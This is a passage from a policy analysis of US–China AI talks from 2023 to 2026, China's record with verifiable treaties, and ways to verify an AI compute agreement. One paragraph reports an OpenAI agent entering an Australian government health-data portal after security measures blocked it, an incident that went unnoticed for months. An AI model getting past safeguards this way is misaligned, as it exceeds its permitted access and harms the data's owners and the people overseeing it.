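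Beijing might value the talks for other reasons, such as learning about American research or building pressure against export controls. The scientists did not ask for relief from chip controls in the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice or London statements, which is some evidence against the export-control motive, though they may have asked in private. The research motive is harder to rule out, but both governments can use the talks to learn about the other's work, and a government seriously considering a deal would also want to know what the other side could detect.

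On balance, the dialogues suggest only that Beijing allows influential experts to endorse verifiable limits in principle, and that it listens to them. That should raise an estimate of (a) slightly. It should raise an estimate of (b) even less, because the government gave up nothing.

The Pugwash conferences, at which American and Soviet scientists met from 1957, suggest how much such talks can achieve. In 1962 scientists from both countries proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to catch secret nuclear tests. Within months the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few of them on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the two governments could not agree on a number. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory,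 and continued testing underground.

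## What government talks from 2023 to 2026 produced

Governments can agree to limits on AI that scientists meeting unofficially can only recommend. Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, announced government talks on AI three times, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of the published results limits what either country's companies may build.

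### Bletchley and Geneva

In November 2023, China attended the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and signed a declaration with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to keep studying the risks together. They did not agree to any limits or inspections.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. China was not part of that agreement, but the British hosts had reserved the session for what they called like-minded countries, so its absence is not evidence that it would have refused.

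Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, and their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, says the first session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, covered AI's risks and global governance. The two governments did not hold a second session while Biden was in office.

Neither government has explained why, but their statements after Geneva suggest they wanted different things. The White House said American officials had raised China's misuse of AI. China said that it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. Biden's officials had already ruled out bargaining over export controls. The coming American election gave Beijing another reason to wait, since a new president could drop whatever Biden agreed to.

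The Geneva talks are weak evidence about whether China would accept verifiable limits on AI. American officials had refused in advance to discuss what China most wanted, and neither side's public account mentions a proposal to limit frontier models.

### The promise on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made their promise about human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, and also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments announced the nuclear promise in similar words, which makes it the clearest AI commitment the two countries share.

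The promise cost both governments little, and to check it each would have to examine the other's nuclear command systems.

Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document on military AI that about sixty countries, including the United States, supported. That document also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China's refusal did not mean that it rejected everything in the document. It may have objected to other parts, or may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

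### Trump and Xi before September 2026

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States refused to sign. The statement was not binding, so China gave up little by signing it.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October. Fortune (2025) reported that Xi listed AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases among the areas where the two countries could cooperate. Trump said that they had discussed sales of computer chips and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying some. He did not say that he had asked for any restraint on AI in return for the chips.

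Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. According to CCTV News, he and Xi agreed there to hold government talks on AI, as Biden and Xi had in 2023. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic.

The United States and China agreed to talk even though relations were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists recent American sanctions on Chinese firms and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Beijing was evidently still willing to discuss AI, at least when the discussion required no concessions.

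### Two texts from one summit

Chinese and US trade negotiators discussed AI during their consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent led the US team. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

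Earlier that month, Bessent had told Americans that they couldn't pause AI development because China wouldn't. He could have asked Chinese officials about this during the talks, but there is no public account of him doing so.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He wanted them to prevent the misuse of AI together and keep it under human control. His remark about guarding was probably a complaint about export controls. Taken literally, though, it would be a reason to oppose inspections, which rivals use to guard against each other.

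The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
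| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the talks are not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the name, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own text on the talks, and Xi was still saying "AI" in November. The disagreement over the name does no harm by itself, but a treaty would need both governments to accept the same definitions.

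The passages on AI set no limits and provide for no inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Trump-Xi summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

### What the incident channel could do

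People usually compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. An AI channel could prevent similar misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers on its own, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government. A quick warning over the channel could prevent retaliation.

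But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. By early October, Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, had told Chinese state television that he understood the channel was already working. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Rudd may be right that officials can now contact each other, but the two sides may not have agreed on when officials are required to do so.

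Governments also cannot warn each other about incidents they don't know about. CCTV News reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026 after security measures had blocked it. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. With a delay like that, the channel would be useless in a crisis unless companies were required to find and report such incidents much faster.

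Both governments risked very little by setting up the channel. Using it honestly would be riskier, because a government that sends an alert reveals to its rival that something has gone wrong and perhaps how the model works. A prompt Chinese warning about a dangerous accident at a Chinese laboratory would therefore be much better evidence of Beijing's intentions than its agreement to set up the channel. Beijing could learn just as much about Washington's intentions from an American warning.

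### An accord with companies, but not with China

Trump made clear that he did not want the September agreement to lead to joint rules. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal on 2 October, a week after the summit. Kratsios had already said that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports, and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

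Trump chose a voluntary agreement with American companies instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

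The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so stricter rules remain possible. For now, it gives Trump little to offer Beijing. He could hardly promise that American companies would stay below some limit when he had just left them to police themselves, and China could fairly ask who would punish a company that exceeded it.

Trump continued the talks with China, most likely because his administration accepts exchanging information and warnings with Beijing but rejects shared rules. Both his refusal and the continued talks fit that policy.

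### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

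Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that Russian officials were also discussing AI's role in nuclear command with American and Chinese officials before the summit. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the three countries could reach consensus on this.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a declaration on 19 November. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders set no timetable for that dialogue, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. If the newspaper's sources were right, the three governments either failed to agree on AI or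 decided to leave it out.

The day after the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Only the broader version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

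The Chinese account does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. He does not mention weapons or military decisions, or say that the countries have agreed to do this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

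Bessent may have treated a general remark by Xi as an agreement, or Beijing may have agreed in private and chosen not to announce it. Beijing did announce the nuclear promise in 2024, so its silence this time is a reason to doubt that the new agreement is as firm as Bessent suggested. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

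A person involved in a decision can still be misled by AI. In a case that CNN reported and CCTV News retold, an American intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked again and found that AI had helped to write the report. The mistake almost led to an armed boarding even though people were making the decisions throughout. A useful agreement would have to specify what the person must check, not just that a person must be involved.

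It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate session. It was still pending on 17 November. The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session or any results from the planned discussion of model testing.

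The dispute over chips continued throughout. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. As in Geneva, the Americans discussed AI risk with China without offering to relax the controls.

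### What each step cost

| Step | What each government gave up | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Almost nothing | There is nothing specific to check |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Officials' time | Yes, by attending |
| Nuclear promise, 2024 | An option that neither wanted | No |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Officials' time | Yes, by attending |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Little until somebody sends an alert | Only if the other side discovers an unreported incident |
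| Human involvement in military AI, 2026, on Bessent's account | Possibly some speed in battle | No |
| Limit on frontier models | Not agreed | Not agreed |
| Inspection of laboratories or data centres | Not agreed | Not agreed |

A government planning to race could have taken every step the two countries agreed on, so the steps are weak evidence for belief (a), that China would accept limits the other side can check. They are equally weak evidence that the United States would accept such limits. They do count against the view that Beijing will not discuss AI risk with Washington at all. If Bessent's account is right and both armed forces follow the military agreement strictly, they could give up some speed, because systems that wait for a person react more slowly.

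Neither government has publicly and formally offered the other a verifiable limit on frontier AI, so neither has refused such an offer. One of them may have made an offer in private, but nothing in either side's account of the summits suggests it.

The two governments have refused different things. Washington would not discuss export controls in 2024, did not sign the Paris statement in 2025, and rejected global rules on AI in 2026. Trump repeated that position in Shenzhen, although according to the Chinese account he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". China stayed out of the 2024 document on military AI, and its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's slowdown proposal in September 2026, but that proposal came from a company.

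Judging only by public statements, the United States has been more opposed to international AI rules than China since Trump returned to office. That doesn't show that China would accept strict rules. While Trump publicly rejects rules, Xi can call for them with little risk of being asked to admit inspectors. His calls would be better evidence if he named a limit and a way to check it, or if he kept calling for rules after an American president had agreed to them.

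Trump's refusals, like Chinese ones, may not show what he would actually accept. He may be seeking a better bargaining position or speaking mainly to American voters and companies. But his officials have also asked the G20 not to govern AI, and he chose a voluntary accord over binding rules at home. Chinese leaders therefore have good reason to think that he would not currently accept limits.

China's trust in Washington matters even if China would prefer mutual restraint. In the earlier example, where a willing China trusted Washington enough to pause six times in ten, the chance that China would hold back was about 0.40. If American refusals cut that trust to three times in ten, the chance falls to 0.20, and the United States should race even with good verification. An American adviser might then say that China would never have held back, even though much of the reason it didn't was that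 it expected the United States to race.

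## China's record on past agreements that limit or inspect

China's record of accepting verifiable limits on other technologies is mixed. It has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times, but for years it has refused to negotiate over the size of its nuclear arsenal.

| What the limit covers | How others check | What China gave up | China's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
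| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Declarations and on-site inspections | Its weapons facilities, and some industrial secrecy | Weaker than America and Russia, which had huge stockpiles |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Seismic stations and other sensors | Further tests, after 45 | Weaker; America had carried out more than 1,000 |
| Nuclear warheads, no agreement | Nothing agreed | Nothing | Much weaker; about a sixth of America's stockpile in 2026 |
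| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Security companies and intelligence agencies | A source of foreign trade secrets | Behind in technology, with more to gain from theft |
| CFCs, phased out by 2010 | National reports and air samples | Cheap chemicals for foam and refrigeration | Poorer than its main partners, with more time to comply |
| Biological weapons, 1984 | Reports that nobody verifies | Unclear | Weaker than the Soviet Union |

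### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare factories that make certain chemicals and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). China ratified it in April 1997 and had received 710 inspections by March 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). An official Chinese report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, records 1,425 declared industrial facilities, most of them in the least sensitive category.

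OPCW inspectors made 28 industrial visits to China in 2016, about one for every fifty declared facilities. Worldwide, they made 241 such visits the following year (OPCW, 2018). Even so, the visits to China refute the strongest hawkish claim, that Beijing will never let foreigners inspect sensitive sites.

The convention required China to give up little. Chemical weapons add little to a nuclear arsenal, and the treaty obliged America and Russia to destroy far larger stockpiles. China declared that it had destroyed its own weapons facilities before ratifying, according to CGTN's *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. There were no OPCW inspectors yet to watch the destruction. China also had reason to welcome some visits, because nearly a quarter of the inspections up to 2016 concerned chemical weapons that Japan's army had abandoned in China.

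The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department had found that China appeared to be violating the convention with research on pharmaceutical-based agents. Routine visits to declared factories cannot show whether such research is happening elsewhere. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of an undeclared site, but the United States has not demanded one in China.

### A test ban that preserved an American advantage

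China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after the last of its 45 known tests. If China always refused second place, as Goldstein and Salib expect it to do over AI, it would have had good reason to stay out, because the ban preserved America's advantage in test data. But the treaty also stopped the United States from adding to its lead, and China could keep building warheads from designs it had already tested.

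Neither country has ratified the treaty, so it is not in force and nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for. But its sensor network already works. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and sometimes much smaller ones at known test sites.

In February 2026 the State Department accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The alleged explosion was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). American officials said China had hidden its testing by setting off explosions in large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. A cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller.

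The evidence is inconclusive. The treaty's sensors recorded two events twelve seconds apart that day, both too small to identify. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that no other government had confirmed the accusation, although it matched some experts' earlier suspicions.

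If the accusation is true, China cheated on a scale it thought was too small for outsiders to notice. A test that small would help mainly with safety and simple low-yield weapons. China has not carried out a large nuclear test since 1996, and other governments would have noticed one.

The two governments discussed the accusation quietly during 2026. CNN reported in October that China had been the first to suggest reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, including weapons laboratories, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that China had made no such proposal. A confirmed offer would have been unusually good evidence that Beijing might open its most sensitive sites on equal terms.

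### Refusing to limit warheads

China has never accepted a cap on its nuclear warheads. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads and finds that it is growing faster than any other country's. By January 2026, China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields. SIPRI puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads and the Russian one at about 4,400, so even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either.

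Beijing calls three-way nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" while its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs, and it wants the biggest nuclear powers to cut first, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. China discussed nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023 but then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

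When Xi met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, he left out China's usual demand that others cut their nuclear arsenals first. That may signal flexibility, but the three leaders agreed only to hold a dialogue. Feng (2026) argues in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that Beijing uses the promise of talks and the threat to walk out to win concessions. The end of the 2023 talks fits that interpretation.

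On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building warheads, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. On SIPRI's figures, that would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads to China's 620. If Trump described the exchange accurately, China named terms on which it would accept a much smaller arsenal than its rival's. It may also have picked a number it expected him to reject, and he called such a cut "a hard thing".

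Beijing has reasons to doubt American promises too. In 2026 Trump let New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expire, and turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits during negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In his first term he left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, as FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* notes. He also left the nuclear agreement with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

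### Promises that outsiders could check

In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. No inspectors enforced the pledge, but security companies could count break-ins. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, covers 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016 and 72 groups that FireEye linked to China. Lawfare reads the report's chart as showing 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than ten a month from autumn 2015. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quotes American security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word.

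This decline began in mid-2014, before the pledge. FireEye attributes it to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. The United States indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions just before Xi signed. At least 13 groups kept breaking into companies in America, Europe and Japan afterwards, though some may have been after military secrets, which the pledge did not cover.

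FireEye could see only some networks, and it would have missed hackers who had become better at hiding. Its figures end in mid-2016. By late 2018, during Trump's trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. The most likely explanation is that China held back while it feared sanctions and wanted good relations, and had less reason for restraint later.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gives a clearer example of cheating followed by correction. It required countries to stop making CFCs for most uses by 2010. China had longer to comply than rich countries, and an international fund helped pay its factories to change their methods. Yet emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, began rising again in about 2013.

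Scientists used air measurements taken outside China to trace much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to the east of the country. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes about 60 percent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China and says the gas was probably produced in violation of the Montreal Protocol.

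Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* reports that emissions then fell, bringing the global total close to its 2008–2012 average by 2019, and that reductions in eastern China after 2017 accounted for roughly 60 percent of the fall. Air samples cannot show why a factory stopped, but companies probably wanted a cheap foaming agent, and Beijing probably enforced the ban once foreign scientists had exposed them.

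The correction was incomplete. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another chemical that destroys ozone. Some industrial uses of it remain legal, so these emissions do not prove a violation.

Beijing has had mixed success in controlling companies in other fields too. In 2019 it restricted all fentanyl-type drugs at the United States' request. American officials have since detected almost none coming directly from China, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But according to The Washington Times (2026), another report from the same service found that the Chinese government had stopped transferring complete missile systems, but that Chinese companies kept selling missile-related goods to Iran and North Korea.

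### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union joined that year and secretly continued a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that the programme existed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

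People who took the Soviet signature as evidence of restraint were wrong for years. But Moscow did not break every treaty. In 1987 it agreed to ban medium-range missiles, and it then destroyed more than 1,800 of them under American inspection, while continuing the biological programme that Americans could not check. Fear also played a part. Ken Alibek, who helped run the biological programme, later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret one too.

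The US State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme until at least the late 1980s, although it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. China's annual reports under the treaty have never mentioned such a programme. The department says it doesn't know whether China has since eliminated it, and nobody else can easily find out because the treaty has no inspections.

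### How far the pattern goes

Goldstein and Salib's claim that China rejects permanent second place explains China's refusal to cap its warheads. The claim also fits the chemical treaty, which required every member to give up all its chemical weapons. The test ban is evidence against the claim, and so is the hacking pledge, which probably restricted China more than the United States.

Another explanation is that China accepts limits on things it can do without. It had little need for chemical weapons, and its factories had substitutes for CFCs, but warheads are central to its defence. The two explanations lead to different forecasts about AI. If China cares most about its rank, it might accept equal limits on both countries' frontier models but reject a slowdown that kept it behind. If it refuses limits on anything vital, it would reject both once it saw frontier AI as vital.

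There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right. The test ban comes closest to an equal limit on something vital, and China signed it, but the treaty's inspections have never begun. China did not let foreign inspectors examine anything it considered vital to its security in any of these cases. It was also the weaker side in nearly all of them, so they offer little evidence of what it would do if its laboratories caught up with America's or moved ahead.

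The evidence on compliance is somewhat firmer. China seems to have kept its promises better when others could detect cheating and respond to it. The most serious accusation that China broke a weapons treaty concerns the one with no inspections, even though people are more likely to discover violations of well-monitored agreements.

Detection also has to be fast. Scientists first reported the unexpected CFC-11 emissions in 2018, about five years after they began to rise. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but a country that cheated on an AI agreement for five years might already have won the race.

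## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

If each side could reliably catch the other cheating, the United States and China could limit AI without trusting each other's motives. In the earlier threshold formula, early detection reduced both the loss from holding back alone and the gain from cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how likely detection must be for a pause to hold. In his illustrative example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival responds too late, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and starts racing again. A purely selfish government would comply if it saw at least a 32 percent chance of being caught in time. If successful cheating brought lasting dominance, worth 20 instead of 3.2, that figure would rise to 92 percent.

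Deterring a government from cheating is easier than reassuring its rival. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three. A country that expected defeat to be permanent would want a much higher chance of detection before it held back.

### What inspectors would check

The two governments would first have to agree on what they were limiting. Leicht and Singer note that American companies have not settled whether to define a slower pace by what models can do or by how laboratories divide their computing power. Computing power is easier to check because it depends on physical chips.

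*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that companies had described all the work in their declared data centres accurately, that this work followed the rules, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. Anyone who wanted to cheat would break whichever requirement was hardest to check, so excellent monitoring of known sites would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to build.

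*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The proposals mostly rely on the same methods and focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones.

**Counting chips.** A registry would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the chips.

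Chips already in use are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

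Beijing already holds some of the records a registry would need, because it required companies to report how many H200 chips they wanted and why. But inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that new factories and better ways of spreading training across many sites could weaken control over chip supply by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

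**Checking training runs.** Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they cannot see what the chips are calculating. A chip with security features that accept only approved system software could keep a signed record of the code and data it used. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, since lone researchers with small budgets have broken similar features made by leading companies. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

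Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing equipment. Power sensors would show whether the chips were working harder than the declared tasks required. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every cable into and out of a data centre, which would store a short code, called a hash, calculated from the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check whether it produced the same hash, so the owner could not secretly substitute other data.

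Inspectors could also check a company's account of its training by repeating parts of it. The company would save copies of its model during training, and inspectors would rerun random stretches on computers they trusted. If the results did not match, the company had probably misreported its training. A company might fake records that passed this check, so inspectors would need further tests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has yet built a practical method that can prove, without prohibitive extra computing, how a company trained a frontier-scale model.

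**Checking deployment.** The same devices could help confirm which model a company was running for its users. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the company's answers and test the declared model for dangerous abilities. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds almost no research on governing models in use rather than in training. This gap matters more as companies improve models by giving them more computing power for each question. A dangerous model might also do harm using too few chips for most of these methods to detect.

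**Asking people.** A large secret project would need engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that checks using spies, interviews and whistleblowers could be ready in under a year. How well these checks worked would depend on how many people knew about the project and how loyal or frightened those people were. A Chinese engineer would take a serious risk by reporting a state project to foreigners, and an American engineer who revealed a classified project could go to prison.

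Amodei wants to place evaluators inside companies, where they would have access to more evidence than visiting inspectors. Leicht and Singer say the evaluators would see internal models, logs and communications. They might notice staff or computing power being moved to an undeclared project, but they could not monitor a laboratory that the government kept secret.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
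|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where new chips go | Feasible while few companies make them | Misses many chips already sold |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Already in use | Miss small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips or equipment | Long used in other treaties | Cannot show what chips calculate |
| Security features on chips | The code and data a chip used | Exist, but probably not secure enough | Each side may distrust the maker |
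| Network taps and sensors | Undeclared work at known sites | Need more development and testing | Could be used for spying |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of training | Not practical at frontier scale | A cheat might fake the records |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Under a year | Depend on people's willingness to talk |
| Embedded evaluators | Undeclared work inside a laboratory | Proposed for American companies | Cover only known laboratories |

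Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large AI projects in six largely independent ways. They expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until more research is done. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors, intelligence agencies and informants.

### A hidden cluster of 20,000 chips

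Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that secretly training a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years would take roughly 20,000 H100 chips running constantly. That number of operations is about fifteen times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5. With cooling, the chips would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes, and fill at least 5,000 square metres.

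If China tried this after signing an agreement, the chips would cost about $600 million at $30,000 each. The government might buy them through smugglers, who reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. It might also set aside chips before the count began. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in November 2026 were thirty times as many as this project would need, so American negotiators would want to know where each one went.

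Satellites would be the best way to find a data centre in a separate building. *How to Catch a GPU* describes an automated classifier that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is cooling equipment, because the large cooling towers normally found beside huge buildings would look strange beside one of only 2,000 square metres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI counts cooling units and their fans to estimate a site's power use.

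A careful cheat would therefore put the chips inside a steel mill or chemical plant. Parshall assumes the cluster would stand out if it used more than a fifth of the plant's electricity, so the plant would need an average load of about 150 megawatts. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much. China has much more heavy industry, and so more places to hide the chips, but inspectors could still draw up a list of sites to visit.

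Electricity records would help less in China than in Parshall's example. He assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, which is reasonable when a government is trying to catch a private actor. But a cheating state could falsify its own power companies' records, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters or would have to rely on satellites and spies. The state could also generate the power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s would use about 130 megawatts, which is within what the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

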